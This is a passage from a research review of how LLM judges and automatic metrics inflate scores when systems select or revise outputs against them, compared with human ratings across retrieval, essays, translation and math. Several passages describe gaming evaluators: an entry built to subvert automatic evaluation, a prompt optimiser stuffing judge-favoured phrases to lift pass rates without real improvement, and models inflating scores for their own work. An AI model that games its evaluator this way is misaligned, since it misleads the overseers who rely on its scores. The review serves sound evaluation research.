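The assessors also saw an improvement, but it was less than half as large, so 0.065 of the measured gain of 0.119 was inflation. The judge had already overrated the unfiltered reports by 0.34, but that error cancels out when the gain is calculated.

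Both columns show the share of sentences with proper support, so one gain can be subtracted from the other. The gap between the judge and the assessors looks smaller in percentage terms, with increases of 14 percent for the judge and 11 percent for the assessors, because the assessors started from a lower score. It looks larger in the number of unsupported sentences, which the filter cut by more than two-thirds according to the judge but by only about a tenth according to the assessors.

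The inflation would also have misled anyone comparing systems. The judge scored the filtered entry 0.175 above the organisers' baseline system, but the assessors scored it 0.009 below.

These human scores required 25,032 judgments of whether a document supported a sentence, but an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of them undone, and the organisers filled the gaps with GPT-5 mini. On 1,000 document-sentence pairs that people had also judged, the model's precision and recall were both about 0.81. It rejected so many sentences that the final scores closely track a version that counts every missing judgment as a failure. If the gaps fell unevenly on the two entries, the assessors' gain of 0.054 could be too high or too low. The overview gives no margin of error for that gain.

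Lawrie and colleagues' results also let us check whether filtered scores are close together only under the judge. For the RAGTIME counterparts of the three versions from the RAG track, the judge gave scores between 0.940 and 0.961, and the assessors gave 0.541, 0.549 and 0.559. The human scores were just as close together, so much of the wide spread in the RAG track probably came from the task. Across all eight filtered entries that have both kinds of score, though, the assessors' scores varied more, with a range of 0.12 against 0.04 for the judge. The entry the assessors rated highest ranked seventh under Auto-ARGUE.

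### A search judge inside the search systems

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) tested a similar leak in search, where a system returns a ranked list of passages instead of a report. The test targeted UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of the relevance judge behind Microsoft's Bing (*UMBRELA*, 2024). UMBRELA grades how relevant a passage is to a query.

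*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that UMBRELA could replace human assessors for ranking whole systems. Ranking 75 entries to a 2024 TREC task by UMBRELA's judgments and by human assessors' judgments gave a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance.

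Clarke and Dietz sorted the passages in each of the 75 entries by UMBRELA's grades, as any participant could have done. They then scored the new lists with both the UMBRELA grades and the human ones. The sorting consistently improved the systems when scored with the human grades. However, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality with UMBRELA's grades, but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human ones.

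Agreement about which systems were better fell as well:

| Entries compared | Kendall's tau, original lists | Kendall's tau, after sorting with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

*Insider Knowledge* cites this result as a fall from 0.89 to 0.63, but the first figure includes fifteen weak systems that are easy to tell apart from the rest. Over the same sixty places, the fall is from 0.84 to 0.63, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 8 to 18 percent. Among the top twenty, agreement was already poor, and the sorting made it only slightly worse. The negative figure for the top five is based on ten pairs of systems, seven of them in the wrong order. Human assessors had graded only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement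 must be noise.

Two entries that a University of Waterloo team submitted to the original contest show that using a judge as a component can bring either a real gain or a mostly false one. For the first, the team sorted the organisers' baseline list by a language model's relevance grades, which moved it from 9th to 4th place by human assessment and from 7th to 3rd by UMBRELA. The second was designed to subvert the automatic evaluation. For this entry, the team pooled passages from fifteen preliminary systems and had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs. UMBRELA placed it 5th, and the human assessors placed it 28th. The team used a published prompt from earlier research, so a developer can exploit the evaluator without knowing the exact wording of its prompt.

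### Whether any safeguard stays independent

Dietz argues in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* that this will happen to whole leaderboards without anyone intending it. Researchers validate a judge on systems that don't contain such judges, and find that its judgments agree well with people's. Developers then add the judge to their systems because it improves results even by human standards. As more of them do this, the systems on the leaderboard stop resembling the ones used to validate the judge, and the ranking increasingly reflects how well each system fits the judge's preferences. In the extreme case, if evaluators defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, BM25 would get a perfect score.

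Dietz thinks the usual safeguards cannot stop this, because developers can build the same safeguards into their systems. They can filter with several judges if the evaluator uses several, and vary their prompts if the evaluator does. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, a plain-language version of the argument, adds that judges from different model families still learned from overlapping text. Human judgment is the exception because developers cannot build it into a system as a reusable component.

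The TREC results support this for the judge's prompts but not for hidden criteria. In RAGTIME, Crucible had Auto-ARGUE's nugget and citation prompts, but the assessors' nuggets were secret. Crucible's nugget coverage stayed close to the median, and Dietz and colleagues report that its two best entries on that measure had not used the nugget filter. A developer cannot copy a list of nuggets before the assessors write it, or a test that an evaluation platform runs without showing it to the developer.

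Even a hidden list can give less protection as earlier lists become public. Crucible's RAGTIME coverage was 0.27 when it chose the most common of its own nuggets, and 0.33 when it chose among them with a classifier trained on the human-written nuggets of the 2024 pilot. Some of that gain may be real, since assessors and readers often want the same things.

A safeguard can also remain useful after a developer copies it. In the normal model of the previous section, selecting from sixteen drafts with one judge gave a true gain of 1.25 and inflation of 1.25. Suppose the developer instead selects by the average score of four judges, whose errors are the same size as before and correlate at 0.5. The true gain rises to 1.39 and inflation falls to 0.87, even when the evaluator uses the same four judges. Averaging reduces the errors that the judges make independently, but not the ones they share.

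Dietz proposes that people write the nuggets before they see any suggestions from a model, because busy reviewers tend to approve whatever a model proposes. The model would then only match nuggets to reports. This keeps the model from influencing the criteria, but it still judges whether reports meet them. People had already written all the nuggets for the 19 requests in *Insider Knowledge*, and the leaked citation prompt still raised the scores.

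The drift of whole leaderboards remains a prediction, because no study here follows a leaderboard over several years. Clarke and Dietz simulated the extreme case, in which every system adopts the evaluator's exact grades at once. Dietz also took part in both the Crucible experiments and the UMBRELA probe, and several of Crucible's developers helped organise RAGTIME, so these results are not fully independent of one another.

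Human ratings also stop being an independent check once developers train reward models on them, because a system can then fit those ratings as it would fit any other judge. Dietz therefore recommends collecting new human ratings of the current systems in every round of evaluation, because a judge's past agreement with people applies only to the kinds of system those people have already seen.

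## Revision loops checked against human ratings and known answers

Selection theory does not cover revision, so a few research teams have measured the inflation directly by running revision loops and comparing the loop judge's scores with human ratings. Others have used tasks with known answers, where they can check whether a revision helped by comparing it with the answer.

### Essays scored with and without their history

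The essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues offers the most direct comparison with human raters. It used 23 personal essays from college applications. A language model, acting as judge, scored each essay against a rubric and suggested improvements. The same model, acting as author, then rewrote the essay using the scores and comments. The loop ran for five rounds.

The rubric described four qualities: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, detail and style. Each received a score from 1 to 10, followed by an overall score on the same scale. The author, the judge and the human raters all had this rubric.

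The 23 raters were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody rated two versions from the same run of the loop. Pan and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores of the judge in the loop, which they call the "online" judge, and with those of the offline judge described earlier. Like the human raters, the offline judge read each essay without its history.

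When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge, which was GPT-3.5 scoring outside the loop, gave scores close to the human ones throughout. The inflation therefore appeared when GPT-3.5 scored essays as part of the loop, not simply because it was the judge.

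The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Human scores lagged behind the online judge's for the middle drafts but rose for the later ones. Pan and colleagues present these results as curves and do not quantify the gap.

They also published a sample GPT-3.5 run, which started from a student's essay about leading a choral-speaking team whose members skipped practice. The judge scored originality separately in this run, so there are five items:

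| Item | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Third rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Depth | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Detail | 5 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Originality | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Conventions | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first rewrite mostly rephrased the student's sentences, yet the score for detail rose from 5 to 8. The second changed a few more words, including "heavy" rain to "torrential" rain, and added two closing sentences about leadership. In the third round the author returned the text unchanged, but the judge lowered the score for detail from 9 to 7. The scores changed far more than the essay did, though one run can't show how often this happens.

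Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge each had access to one or three previous rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 runs per model. With GPT-3.5, the online judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles had the same amount of history, and diverged further with three rounds than with one. When the amounts differed, the gap was not statistically significant.

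They think a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Access to earlier drafts cannot be the whole cause, because the judge had at least one earlier round in every combination. But each combination had only 23 essays, so a gap that did not reach significance could still be real.

Human raters and the online judge kept agreeing only on the conventions item, where both scores rose from round to round. On the other items, the human scores levelled off after the first rewrite or fell in the last few rounds. This makes sense if inflation needs room for interpretation, since people disagree less about comma placement than about depth.

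The human raters used the same rubric as the loop, so the experiment measures only the inflation specific to the judge and would not detect faults in the rubric.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023. Nobody appears to have repeated it with human raters and models from 2025 or 2026. However, there is newer evidence that a judge's scores depend on what else is in its prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave a supposed earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

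Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition, by an average of 0.025 to 0.71 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet shifted the most, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.41. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one text, an earlier score of 3.9 had about the same effect as one of 1.0. On another text, an instruction to disregard earlier scores did not reduce the shift.

The same problem appeared on a task with human labels. GPT-4.1 re-checked 222 marketing messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when the prompt left out the old label and 11.3 percent when the prompt included it.

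Kapetanovic and colleagues show that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-3.5. They tested only low earlier scores, however, so their results do not show that a history of rising scores makes the next one higher. The simplest precaution is to score every draft in a fresh context, as the offline judge did.

### What happens over many rounds

Inflation can also grow when the model has little of the loop's history. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran loops of up to ten rounds in which the model was given only the latest draft and comments. One of the three tasks was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. The model listed the errors in its own translation, and the program deducted one point for each minor error and five for each major one, up to 25. The model then rewrote the translation, and the program kept the new version only if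 the model's own score for it was higher.

That acceptance rule adds selection to revision, so the program also kept rewrites that the model had merely overrated.

Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus the true quality, averaged over the outputs. The increase in self-bias between the first draft and the last is therefore exactly the inflation, because it equals the gain in the model's scores minus the gain in true quality. To check this against human judgment, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations, using the same error scheme as the models. On the 25-point scale the results were:

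| Model | Self-bias, first draft | Self-bias, after ten rounds | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 8.0 |

Human scores did not measurably improve for any of the three models, so almost all of the measured gain was inflation. GPT-3.5 has the smallest figure only because it already overrated its first drafts by nearly 20 points, which left little room to overrate the revisions even more.

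One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 first translated this as four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human marker scored the translation −11. After two rewrites, the wording had changed, but the translation still described rats with diabetes. The human marker again gave it −11, while GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

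These figures are rough because they come from only one marker and a small sample. For the full set of 400 sentences, Xu and colleagues used BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a human-written reference. The scores GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rose over the ten rounds, while the BLEURT scores stayed flat. All six models they tested overrated their own translations, by a growing margin as the loop went on.

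The rewritten translations scored higher on another automatic measure for fluency and ease of understanding, but no higher for accuracy. A reader who doesn't know Yoruba could easily mistake them for better translations.

On a task with an exact check, the revision loop improved the results, but by less than the model estimated. The task was to write a text using about 30 given words, and a program tested whether all of them appeared. GPT-3.5 succeeded in about 2 percent of its first drafts and about 20 percent by the fifth round. Its own estimate of its success rose much faster, and the true rate then stopped improving.

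In the translation loop, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved steadily on BLEURT when they received accurate feedback from another model, which marked their errors using the reference translation. But BLEURT uses the same reference, so the feedback leaked part of the evaluation. The result shows that the models could correct errors that were pointed out to them. A developer translating a new text has no reference to supply such feedback.

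Selection alone increased self-bias, as more rounds of revision did. When LLaMA2-7B chose the best of 32 of its own translations, its self-bias was 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 for a single draft.

Later work with labelled data also suggests stopping early. *GIER* (2025) tested five rounds of self-refinement on a task that included finding evidence for or against a scientific claim. The share of relevant evidence that the model found rose by 8.3, 5.4 and 1.7 percent in the first three rounds, then barely changed, then fell. Precision dropped steadily because the model also cited more irrelevant sentences. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that when a model optimises a program step by step, the gap between visible and hidden scores widens as the steps accumulate.

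### Rewrites that human readers preferred

Part of a measured gain can hold up when the loop judge was trained on data from people with the relevant skill. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on paragraphs written by a language model and then edited by trained writers. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The reward model had no written rubric, so whatever it learned about good prose came from those edits and scores.

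The team then generated 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and product marketing with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. A second model, trained on the same edits, produced 20 edited versions of each draft by finding and replacing weak phrases. The program discarded any version that the reward model scored below the original. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked three texts by overall quality: the first draft, a random surviving edit and the edit with the highest reward.

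The edit that the reward model scored highest had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. The random edit averaged 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Editing alone thus improved the average rank by 0.17, and selecting the highest-scoring edit improved it by another 0.51, which was most of the total gain.

The writers agreed with the reward model on which of two texts was better in 66 percent of comparisons. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two scores were:

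| Difference in reward score | Chance that a writer prefers the higher-scoring text |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points or less | 55% |
| More than 1 point | 72% |
| More than 3 points | 80% |

When two texts differ by half a point, any one reader's preference between them is therefore close to chance. Half a point still corresponds to two or three expert edits, since each edit raised the median reward by about 0.2 points when Chakrabarty and colleagues applied them one at a time.

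Unlike the raters in the essay experiment, these writers ranked the texts without a rubric, so they could penalise faults that the reward model had not learned to recognise. This makes the study a broader test of whether the gain was real. But ranks and reward scores are on different scales, so the study gives no figure for inflation. The writers came from the same kind of creative-writing programme as the editors whose work trained the reward model, so ordinary readers of marketing copy might disagree with the model more.

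The choice of judge probably mattered a great deal, because GPT-4o would have given the revision loop a much poorer target than the reward model did. On the team's benchmark of 4,729 comparisons between texts, the reward model picked the preferred text 74 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, largely because it favored machine-written prose over human prose.

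Results were more mixed in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a simulation of peer review. A DeepSeek model reviewed machine-learning papers and scored them from 1 to 10. Another DeepSeek model revised the papers that averaged below 6, and the reviewer scored them again. The average score rose by 0.30 points for 22 papers written by a model and by 0.36 for 35 written by people.

For the 22 model-written papers, human annotators compared the original and revised versions of the passages that the reviews had criticised. Of the 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed, 81 (47 percent) had improved. Some of the gain was therefore real, but the annotators did not score whole papers, so their result cannot be compared with the reviewer's 0.30.

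There are two reasons to think the reviewer's scores overstate the improvement. First, the team revised only papers that had just received low scores. Some of those scores were low by chance, so a second review would probably have raised the average even without any changes. Second, the reviewer gave higher scores to polished wording. When a model polished 40 percent of the text in human-written papers while preserving their content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That gain of 0.25 is nearly as large as the gain from revision, although the two were measured on different papers.

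Li and colleagues had human annotators compare the 15 pairs of papers on matching topics with the largest differences in the reviewer's scores. The reviewer had given the model-written papers an average of 6.5 and the human-written ones 5.7, but the annotators preferred the human-written paper in 57 percent of their judgments and the model-written one in 33 percent.

### Answers that are either right or wrong

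A program can grade a numerical answer to a math problem by comparing it with the correct one, so the grade doesn't depend on taste. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, used such problems to test whether review helps when the reviewer can't see the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers and got 52 right. A reviewer then read each problem and the end of the solution, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written criticism. Gemini could revise once after a rejection.

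Every reviewer received the same 100 solutions, so differences in the results come from the review step. When Gemini reviewed its own work, accuracy rose from 52 to 58 percent, which was not a statistically significant gain. Review by gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different developer, raised it significantly, to 64 percent. With the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B as reviewer, accuracy stayed at 52 percent, and the process used twice as many tokens as no review.

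The rejections show where the difference came from:

| Result of the rejection | Gemini reviewing itself | gpt-oss-20b reviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer corrected | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answer spoiled | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answer replaced by another wrong one | 23 | 12 |
| Answer unchanged | 24 | 4 |
| Total rejections | 59 | 28 |

Gemini rejected 85 percent of its own wrong solutions, compared with 56 percent for gpt-oss-20b. But it also rejected 18 of its 52 correct solutions, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only one. Self-review did little damage because Gemini kept its original answer in 15 of those 18 cases. In the other three, it followed the criticism and got the problem wrong.

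Self-review changed 35 answers, for a net gain of only six correct ones. Measuring a revision loop by its activity, such as the number of criticisms the reviser acted on, can therefore make it look much more effective than it is.

No judge scored the final answers, so the 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20b cannot be inflated the way an essay score can. It shows that critique-and-revise can really improve answers when the reviewer has no access to the correct answer or any part of the evaluation. The experiment does not establish whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it was a more capable reviewer, as the title suggests, or because it came from another model family and made different mistakes. The 6-point difference between the two reviewers was too small to be statistically significant with 100 problems. Tanveer describes the experiment as a controlled pilot.

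Known answers can also show when a judge's scores have risen without any gain in correctness. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned from its own verdicts on school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the judge's pass rate rose from about 65 percent to between 81 and 86 percent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24 percent.

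### Loops that rewrite the prompt

Some loops revise not a single answer but the instructions a system uses for every later request. Their scores can be inflated even when every answer is marked correctly. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies a loop in which a model reads four failed cases and writes four new versions of the instructions. The loop tests each version on a set of questions with known answers and keeps the best.

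The winning version usually owes part of its score to luck, because the questions used to select it happened to suit it. The paper defines inflation as the loop's own score minus accuracy on questions that the loop has not used. It found that across nine settings, with 8 to 256 questions in the selection set, the gains shrank on unused questions by about as much as would be expected from sampling noise. This is the regressional effect from selection theory, caused here by the luck of the questions rather than a judge's errors. Selecting on more questions reduces the inflation, which can be detected by testing the winning version on new questions.

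A fresh set of questions does not help when the judge is at fault. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes the production case mentioned earlier, in which a judge's pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent while the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same. The system reviews contract clauses for breaches of company policy. Human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the policy, which words broke it and why. The evaluation scored these three parts separately, and only the third needed a language model, to judge whether the system's explanation matched the human one.

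An optimiser rewrote the system's prompt to raise these scores and arrived at a version that began every explanation with stock phrases full of the terms the judge rewarded. According to Wahi, nothing in the record of earlier changes had pointed the optimiser towards those terms. It found them by trial and error against the judge, so keeping the rubric secret would not necessarily have prevented this.

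The case is informative because the same outputs had both a judge's score and a score from human labels, but the two scores measured different things. People did not rate the explanations before and after, so the case does not prove that the explanations hadn't improved at all. Wahi also describes the same judge failing a sound explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, the original 23.1 percent was too low, and part of the jump came from the judge no longer rejecting good explanations. The gain would still be inflated, since the reasoning was no better, but the later score might be more accurate than the earlier one.

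Each test set used to score explanations has fewer than 20 cases, so 23.1 percent must be 3 out of 13, and 80.0 percent must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15. If both figures come from the same test set, the judge must have scored a different number of explanations each time, so the two percentages are not fully comparable.

Each figure also comes from a single run, on models from one developer, in a system that outsiders cannot inspect. Wahi recorded failures as they turned up during other work and warns against using the list to infer how often they occur. A report like this can show that an ordinary optimiser will find and exploit a judge's weakness without anyone intending it, but other developers cannot use it to estimate how likely that is or how large the inflation would be in their own systems. In a later paper, Wahi likewise treats the case as evidence of exploitation rather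 than as a controlled estimate.

The same production report has a more encouraging result from its largest test set, of 100 contracts. The optimiser worked with 81 cases and had no access to the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the first group and 10.5 on the second, so the new prompt was evidently not just overfitted to the 81 cases. But the same language model judged both groups, and a prompt fitted to that judge would have produced the same pattern. Distinguishing real improvement from fitting to the judge requires human raters or, more cheaply, a different judge model, which other researchers have used to re-score the results of prompt optimisers.

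## Best-of-n selection checked by human raters

Machine translation offers the clearest evidence on how much of a selection gain people can confirm. Researchers have many automatic metrics, and for years they have used them both to choose among candidate translations and to evaluate the results. They can also hire professional translators, who usually mark errors under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), with the same deductions for minor and major errors as in the Yoruba translations of the previous section. Because the source text determines what a translation should say, raters' personal taste matters less than it does with an essay.

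The judges in most of these studies are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. They have no written rubric, and many were trained on similar data. The studies therefore test whether a held-out judge is still independent of the loop judge when both have learned much the same standard of quality.

### Two ways to choose a translation

Quality-estimation reranking is best-of-n selection in its simplest form. It scores every candidate translation with a metric that uses the source text but no human reference translation, and returns the highest-scoring one.

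Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding takes a metric that compares a translation with a reference and uses the model's own candidates as the references. It returns the candidate with the highest average score against all of them.

The second method, MBR, requires more computation. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) points out that reranking needs one evaluation per candidate, while the number MBR needs grows with the square of n. For 128 candidates, reranking needs 128 evaluations and MBR needs about 16,000.

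### Selection with one metric or with several

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 candidates for each source text. They selected from these candidates with many metrics, then scored each set of selections with many metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next token at every step.

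On XCOMET-XXL, one of the metrics, the greedy translations averaged 82.3 out of 100. Translations selected using XCOMET-XXL itself averaged 89.9, a gain of 7.6 points, while those selected using MetricX, another neural metric, averaged 85.5, a gain of 3.2. But metrics that count the words or characters a translation shares with a human reference scored the selected translations below the greedy ones.

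A developer who selected translations with MetricX and evaluated them with XCOMET-XXL, following the usual advice to use a different metric for evaluation, would have reported an improvement of 3.2 points. To check such claims, human raters annotated 400 segments in each of six language pairs. They did not rate translations selected with a single metric above those from greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues conclude that a neural metric overestimates the quality of translations selected with the same metric or a different neural one.

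The difference between 7.6 and 3.2 does not exactly measure judge-specific inflation as defined earlier, because the two figures describe different translations. MetricX may have chosen better or worse translations than XCOMET-XXL. Only one rater annotated each translation, so a small real gain from single-metric selection could also have gone unnoticed.

Selection with an ensemble of metrics did beat greedy decoding in the human ratings. An ensemble can, for example, choose the candidate with the best average rank across the metrics, so a candidate that one metric overrates wins only if the others also rank it highly. The improvement over greedy decoding is consistent with the earlier calculation for four averaged judges. But an ensemble uses metrics that an evaluator might otherwise have held out.

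### An earlier study in which translators preferred the selections

Three years earlier, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) found in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* that selection with a single metric did help. The two studies share an author. The 2021 team drew 1,000 candidates per sentence and selected among them by MBR, testing several metrics, including two versions of the neural metric BLEURT. Their baseline was beam search, which looks for a translation with close to the highest probability. Nine professional translators annotated the results.

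For English to German, some of the results were:

| Translation | BLEURT v0.1 | BLEURT v0.2 | BLEU (word overlap) | MQM error points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 26.8 | 71.6 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| Selected with YiSi | 26.4 | 71.6 | 34.2 | 2.45 |
| Selected with BLEURT v0.1 | 50.0 | 77.1 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| Selected with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.9 | 79.0 | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 37.1 | 75.6 | 31.5 | 0.39 |

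Selecting with either BLEURT version reduced error points by about a fifth, and both reductions were statistically significant. Selecting with YiSi, an older neural metric not trained on human ratings, raised the YiSi score but produced more error points than beam search.

Selecting translations with BLEURT v0.1 improved them, but by much less than the BLEURT scores suggested. As a fraction of the gap between beam search and the human translation on each measure, the gain was 2.25 by v0.1's own scores, 1.38 by those of the held-out BLEURT v0.2, and 0.28 by the translators' ratings. Both versions thus scored the selected translations above the human one, which had a quarter as many error points. Changing the judge removed less than half of the inflation, as one might expect from two versions of the same metric.

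Word overlap was no better as a check. BLEU fell by 5 and 9 points for the translations that people preferred to those from beam search, because the preferred translations were worded less like the reference. A fall in BLEU is therefore weak evidence that selection has done harm, and the similar falls that Kovacs and colleagues saw cannot show whether it did without the human ratings.

One likely reason the human results differ is that some baselines had more room for improvement. In English to German, beam search had five times the error points of a human translation. In German to English, it had 0.35 points, already fewer than the human translation's 0.45. Selection with BLEURT v0.2 lowered this to 0.27, but Freitag and colleagues did not mark the difference as significant. The 2021 translation model was also weaker than the kind of model in use by 2024, and even a crude judge can find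 a better draft when the model is weak.

Metrics may also be less reliable on the output of newer models. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), professional editors chose which of several machine translations to correct, with a quality-estimation score displayed beside each. They often did not choose the one with the highest score. The scores predicted quality better for weaker systems than for the strongest one, and better for traditional translation models than for large language models. If that holds generally, the true gain from selection shrinks as models improve, because the drafts have fewer errors to avoid and the judge is worse at telling them apart.

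### Interference between related metrics

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) name the problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. It occurs when the metric used for evaluation, or one closely related to it, has already influenced the system's output. The influence is direct when developers use the metric to select among finished translations, and indirect when they use it to select training data. As the researchers expected, direct influence distorted scores more than indirect influence.

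The direct case used 20 candidates per source text from the translation model Tower-v2-7B and selected among them by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. For English to Chinese, selection with the neural metric COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points over greedy decoding. An earlier study of how metric gains relate to human preferences suggests that, with a gain of this size, people will prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90 percent of the time. That estimate came from systems not selected with the metric, so it overstates the chance here.

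When Pombal and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one, without selection, COMET and the overlap metric chrF agreed on whether individual translations had improved or worsened in over 70 percent of cases. When they applied COMET selection to the smaller model instead, agreement fell to about 63 percent. Most of the new disagreements were translations that COMET scored higher and chrF lower. Selection with BLEURT distorted the COMET scores in the same way, though less strongly.

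Some of that pattern could arise because chrF penalises good paraphrases, so the comparison with human ratings matters more. For that comparison, Pombal and colleagues used data from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where human raters had scored COMET-selected English-to-Chinese output from a Tower system. They found the same distortion between COMET scores and human scores. Across that year's eleven language pairs, the Tower system came first in every automatic ranking but not in every human one.

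They also tried two language models trained as judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese to English. Higher scores are better in every column:

| Selection method | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 |
| Selected with Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 |
| Selected with InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 |
| Selected with COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 |

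Each judge's scores rose much more for its own selections than for the other judge's. Prometheus 2's score rose by 0.52 points with its own selections and 0.12 with InstructScore's. InstructScore's score rose by 1.21 with its own selections and 0.08 with Prometheus 2's. COMET scores were lower for both judges' selections than for greedy decoding. Nobody collected human ratings for this part, so it is unclear whether the selections were slightly better, as the other language model judge's scores suggest, or worse, as COMET's suggest. But the results show that most of the gain a language model judge measures for its own selections can disappear when another judge scores them.

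Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. It learns how COMET scores relate to other metrics' scores on translations that COMET did not help select, then uses the other metrics' scores for the selected translations to predict what COMET would normally have given them. Corrected and uncorrected COMET scores agreed equally well with the human ranking of systems, at 0.828 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. When the comparison included only the strongest rivals, the corrected scores did slightly better, at 0.685 compared with 0.678.

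XCOMET and MetricX, which were not used in the selection, reached 0.820 and 0.822 in that test, so neither would have ranked the Tower system more accurately than COMET did.

The organisers of the 2025 contest combined five metrics from three families into an automatic ranking, including two language model judges, Command A and GPT-4.1. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in this ranking for all but one language pair. Human raters placed it lower in most of those pairs. In English to Icelandic, they gave it 63.2 out of 100, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

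This system's training signal included a larger version of one of the organisers' metrics and a language model judge prompted in the same style as theirs. Kocmi and colleagues say this may explain the discrepancy. They saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or reranking. Combining several evaluation metrics therefore does not guarantee protection against inflation when entrants have optimised for those metrics or closely related ones.

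### Selection from up to 1,024 drafts

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, took these warnings into account from the start. They used one metric, CometKiwi, only for selection and a varied set of others only for evaluation. The drafts came from five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, and the number of drafts ranged from 1 to 1,024. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English-to-Japanese segments for each model size, marking the errors before giving a score out of 100. Their average scores were:

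| Model size (parameters) | One draft | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

Human raters saw an improvement at every model size, but the larger models gained much less than the two smallest. This again fits with selection helping most where there is most to fix. The human reference translation scored 73.5, so the largest models had little left to gain by this measure.

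These results, obtained by selecting with a single metric, seem to contradict those of Kovacs and colleagues, but the two studies used different baselines. Tan and colleagues used a single draft sampled at random at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that lets the model choose less probable words fairly often. Greedy decoding avoids many of the resulting errors without extra computation. A random draft is the right baseline for testing selection theory, which predicts the gain over an average draft. A developer deciding whether selection is worth the expense needs a comparison with the best output obtainable without it, and Tan and colleagues did not have people rate greedy translations.

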